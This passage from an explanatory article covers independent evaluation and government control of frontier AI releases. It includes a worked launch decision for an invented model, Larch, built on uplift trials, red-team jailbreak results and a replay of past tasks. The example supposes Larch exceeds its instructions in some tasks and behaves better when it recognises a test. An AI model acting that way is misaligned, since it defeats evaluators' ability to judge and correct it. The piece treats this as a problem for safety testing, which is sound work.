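| Goodfire | Analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

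This is far better access than three days with a finished model. Transluce's task comes closest to addressing the complaint about self-grading, because Transluce examines the tests themselves. But ITPro's account doesn't mention evaluators having any power to stop a release. OpenAI can still launch over an evaluator's objection, though a published objection would make that more embarrassing.

The signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have promised independent assessments of their safety controls, and OpenAI says the embedded work supports its commitments under the accord. Because the accord is voluntary, nobody can force a company to accept an auditor it dislikes or to wait for the audit before it launches.

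Proposals for government control are at an earlier stage. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want shared standards for the industry. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to exceed a set level of capability. OpenAI argues that this would keep more cautious companies from losing ground to less cautious ones. It did not specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. A few hours earlier, Dario Amodei had proposed laws on the pace of frontier development. Both plans were still proposals at the start of December.

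OpenAI would set its limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published figures come from internal code, so nobody else can verify them. If a regulator relied on a number that only the developer could calculate, it would still depend on the developer's assessment of its own model.

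Formal government approval would remove the developer's financial interest from the final decision. The agency would need far more testing time than AISI's four days with GPT-6.2 Astra. Its officials would also have their own incentives, because people would blame them if a model they approved caused a disaster, but few would notice the benefits lost if they refused a safe one. A government that isn't ready for formal approval could start by requiring each developer to publish its safety case before release, with a reply from a reviewer it didn't choose. The developer would still decide, but it would have to answer the reviewer's objections first.

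### A worked decision

Suppose a company wants to release Larch, an invented model that can run laboratory software and send emails for its users. Before testing, the company wrote three rules.

- It will use its strongest biological safeguards unless experts can rule out dangerous help.
- If a team finds a universal jailbreak in under 40 hours, the general launch waits until new attackers have failed for 40 hours.
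- Larch may exceed its instructions in at most 0.5% of realistic tasks, by the company's best estimate, leaving out tasks in which it recognised a test.

The results conflict.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Virology questions | Larch beats the specialists |
| Uplift trial | 6 of 20 novices finish the task with Larch, and 5 of 20 without it |
| Two pandemic scientists | One finds its ideas dangerous, and the other sees nothing new |
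| Red team with ordinary accounts | No universal jailbreak in 40 hours |
| Red team that knows how the filters work | A universal jailbreak in 11 hours, which engineers have since blocked |
| Public bounty on last year's model with the new filters | 400 people find no universal jailbreak |
| Replay of 20,000 past tasks | Larch exceeds its instructions in 60, and recognises about a third of the tasks as tests |

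The capability results don't rule out dangerous help, because the trial is too small and the scientists disagree. The company therefore applies the strongest safeguards, which lets it decide on this launch without knowing which scientist is right.

The argument for a general release now depends on those safeguards, and a team broke them in 11 hours. The two failed attacks don't outweigh that result, since one team knew less and the public was attacking an older model. The engineers have blocked the reported method, but nobody has looked for another. The company's rule requires it to delay the general launch.

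Larch failed 60 of the 20,000 tasks in the replay, and that rate of 0.3% would pass comfortably. But it may be too low, because Larch may have behaved well whenever it recognised a test. If so, all 60 failures came from the roughly 13,300 tasks it didn't recognise as tests, and the rate on those is 0.45%, with a 95% range of about 0.34% to 0.58%. Larch still passes on the best estimate, but narrowly.

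The company could reasonably release Larch to 200 laboratories it has vetted, keep the safeguards on, and have a person approve every email before Larch sends it. Vetting makes misuse less likely, and the approval step limits the damage if Larch oversteps.

The company can also pay for more evidence. A test is worth little if every plausible result would lead to the same decision, so the company estimates how likely each test is to change its plans.

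| Extra test | Time | Chance of changing the decision |
|---|---|---|
| A larger uplift trial | Six months | About 5%, if it shows so little benefit that the company can relax the safeguards |
| A third pandemic scientist | One week | Almost none, because the safeguards would stay |
| Another bounty on last year's model | Four weeks | Almost none, because the rule requires attacks on the repaired version of Larch |
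| A more realistic replay | One week | About 20%, if the rate turns out to be above 0.5% |
| Two new teams attacking the repaired version | Two weeks | About 55%, if both fail and the general launch can go ahead |

The new attack is the most valuable and is worth hiring two teams for. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the repair is strong, meaning that no such team could break it in 40 hours, and that each team has a 70% chance of breaking a weak repair in that time. If one team fails, the chance that the repair is strong rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), or 77%. If two teams fail independently, it rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3²), or 92%.

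The chance that the company launches with a weak repair is 15% with one team and 4.5% with two. The teams can work at the same time, so the second costs money but doesn't delay the launch. They should come from different companies and use different methods, or the second may miss what the first missed.

The replay is a good test to run second. It takes a week, and its results could stop the limited release, so the company should run it before any laboratory gets Larch.

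If one of the new teams breaks the safeguards after 35 hours, the general launch does not go ahead yet, because 35 hours is less than the required 40. This applies even though the first jailbreak took less than a third as long.
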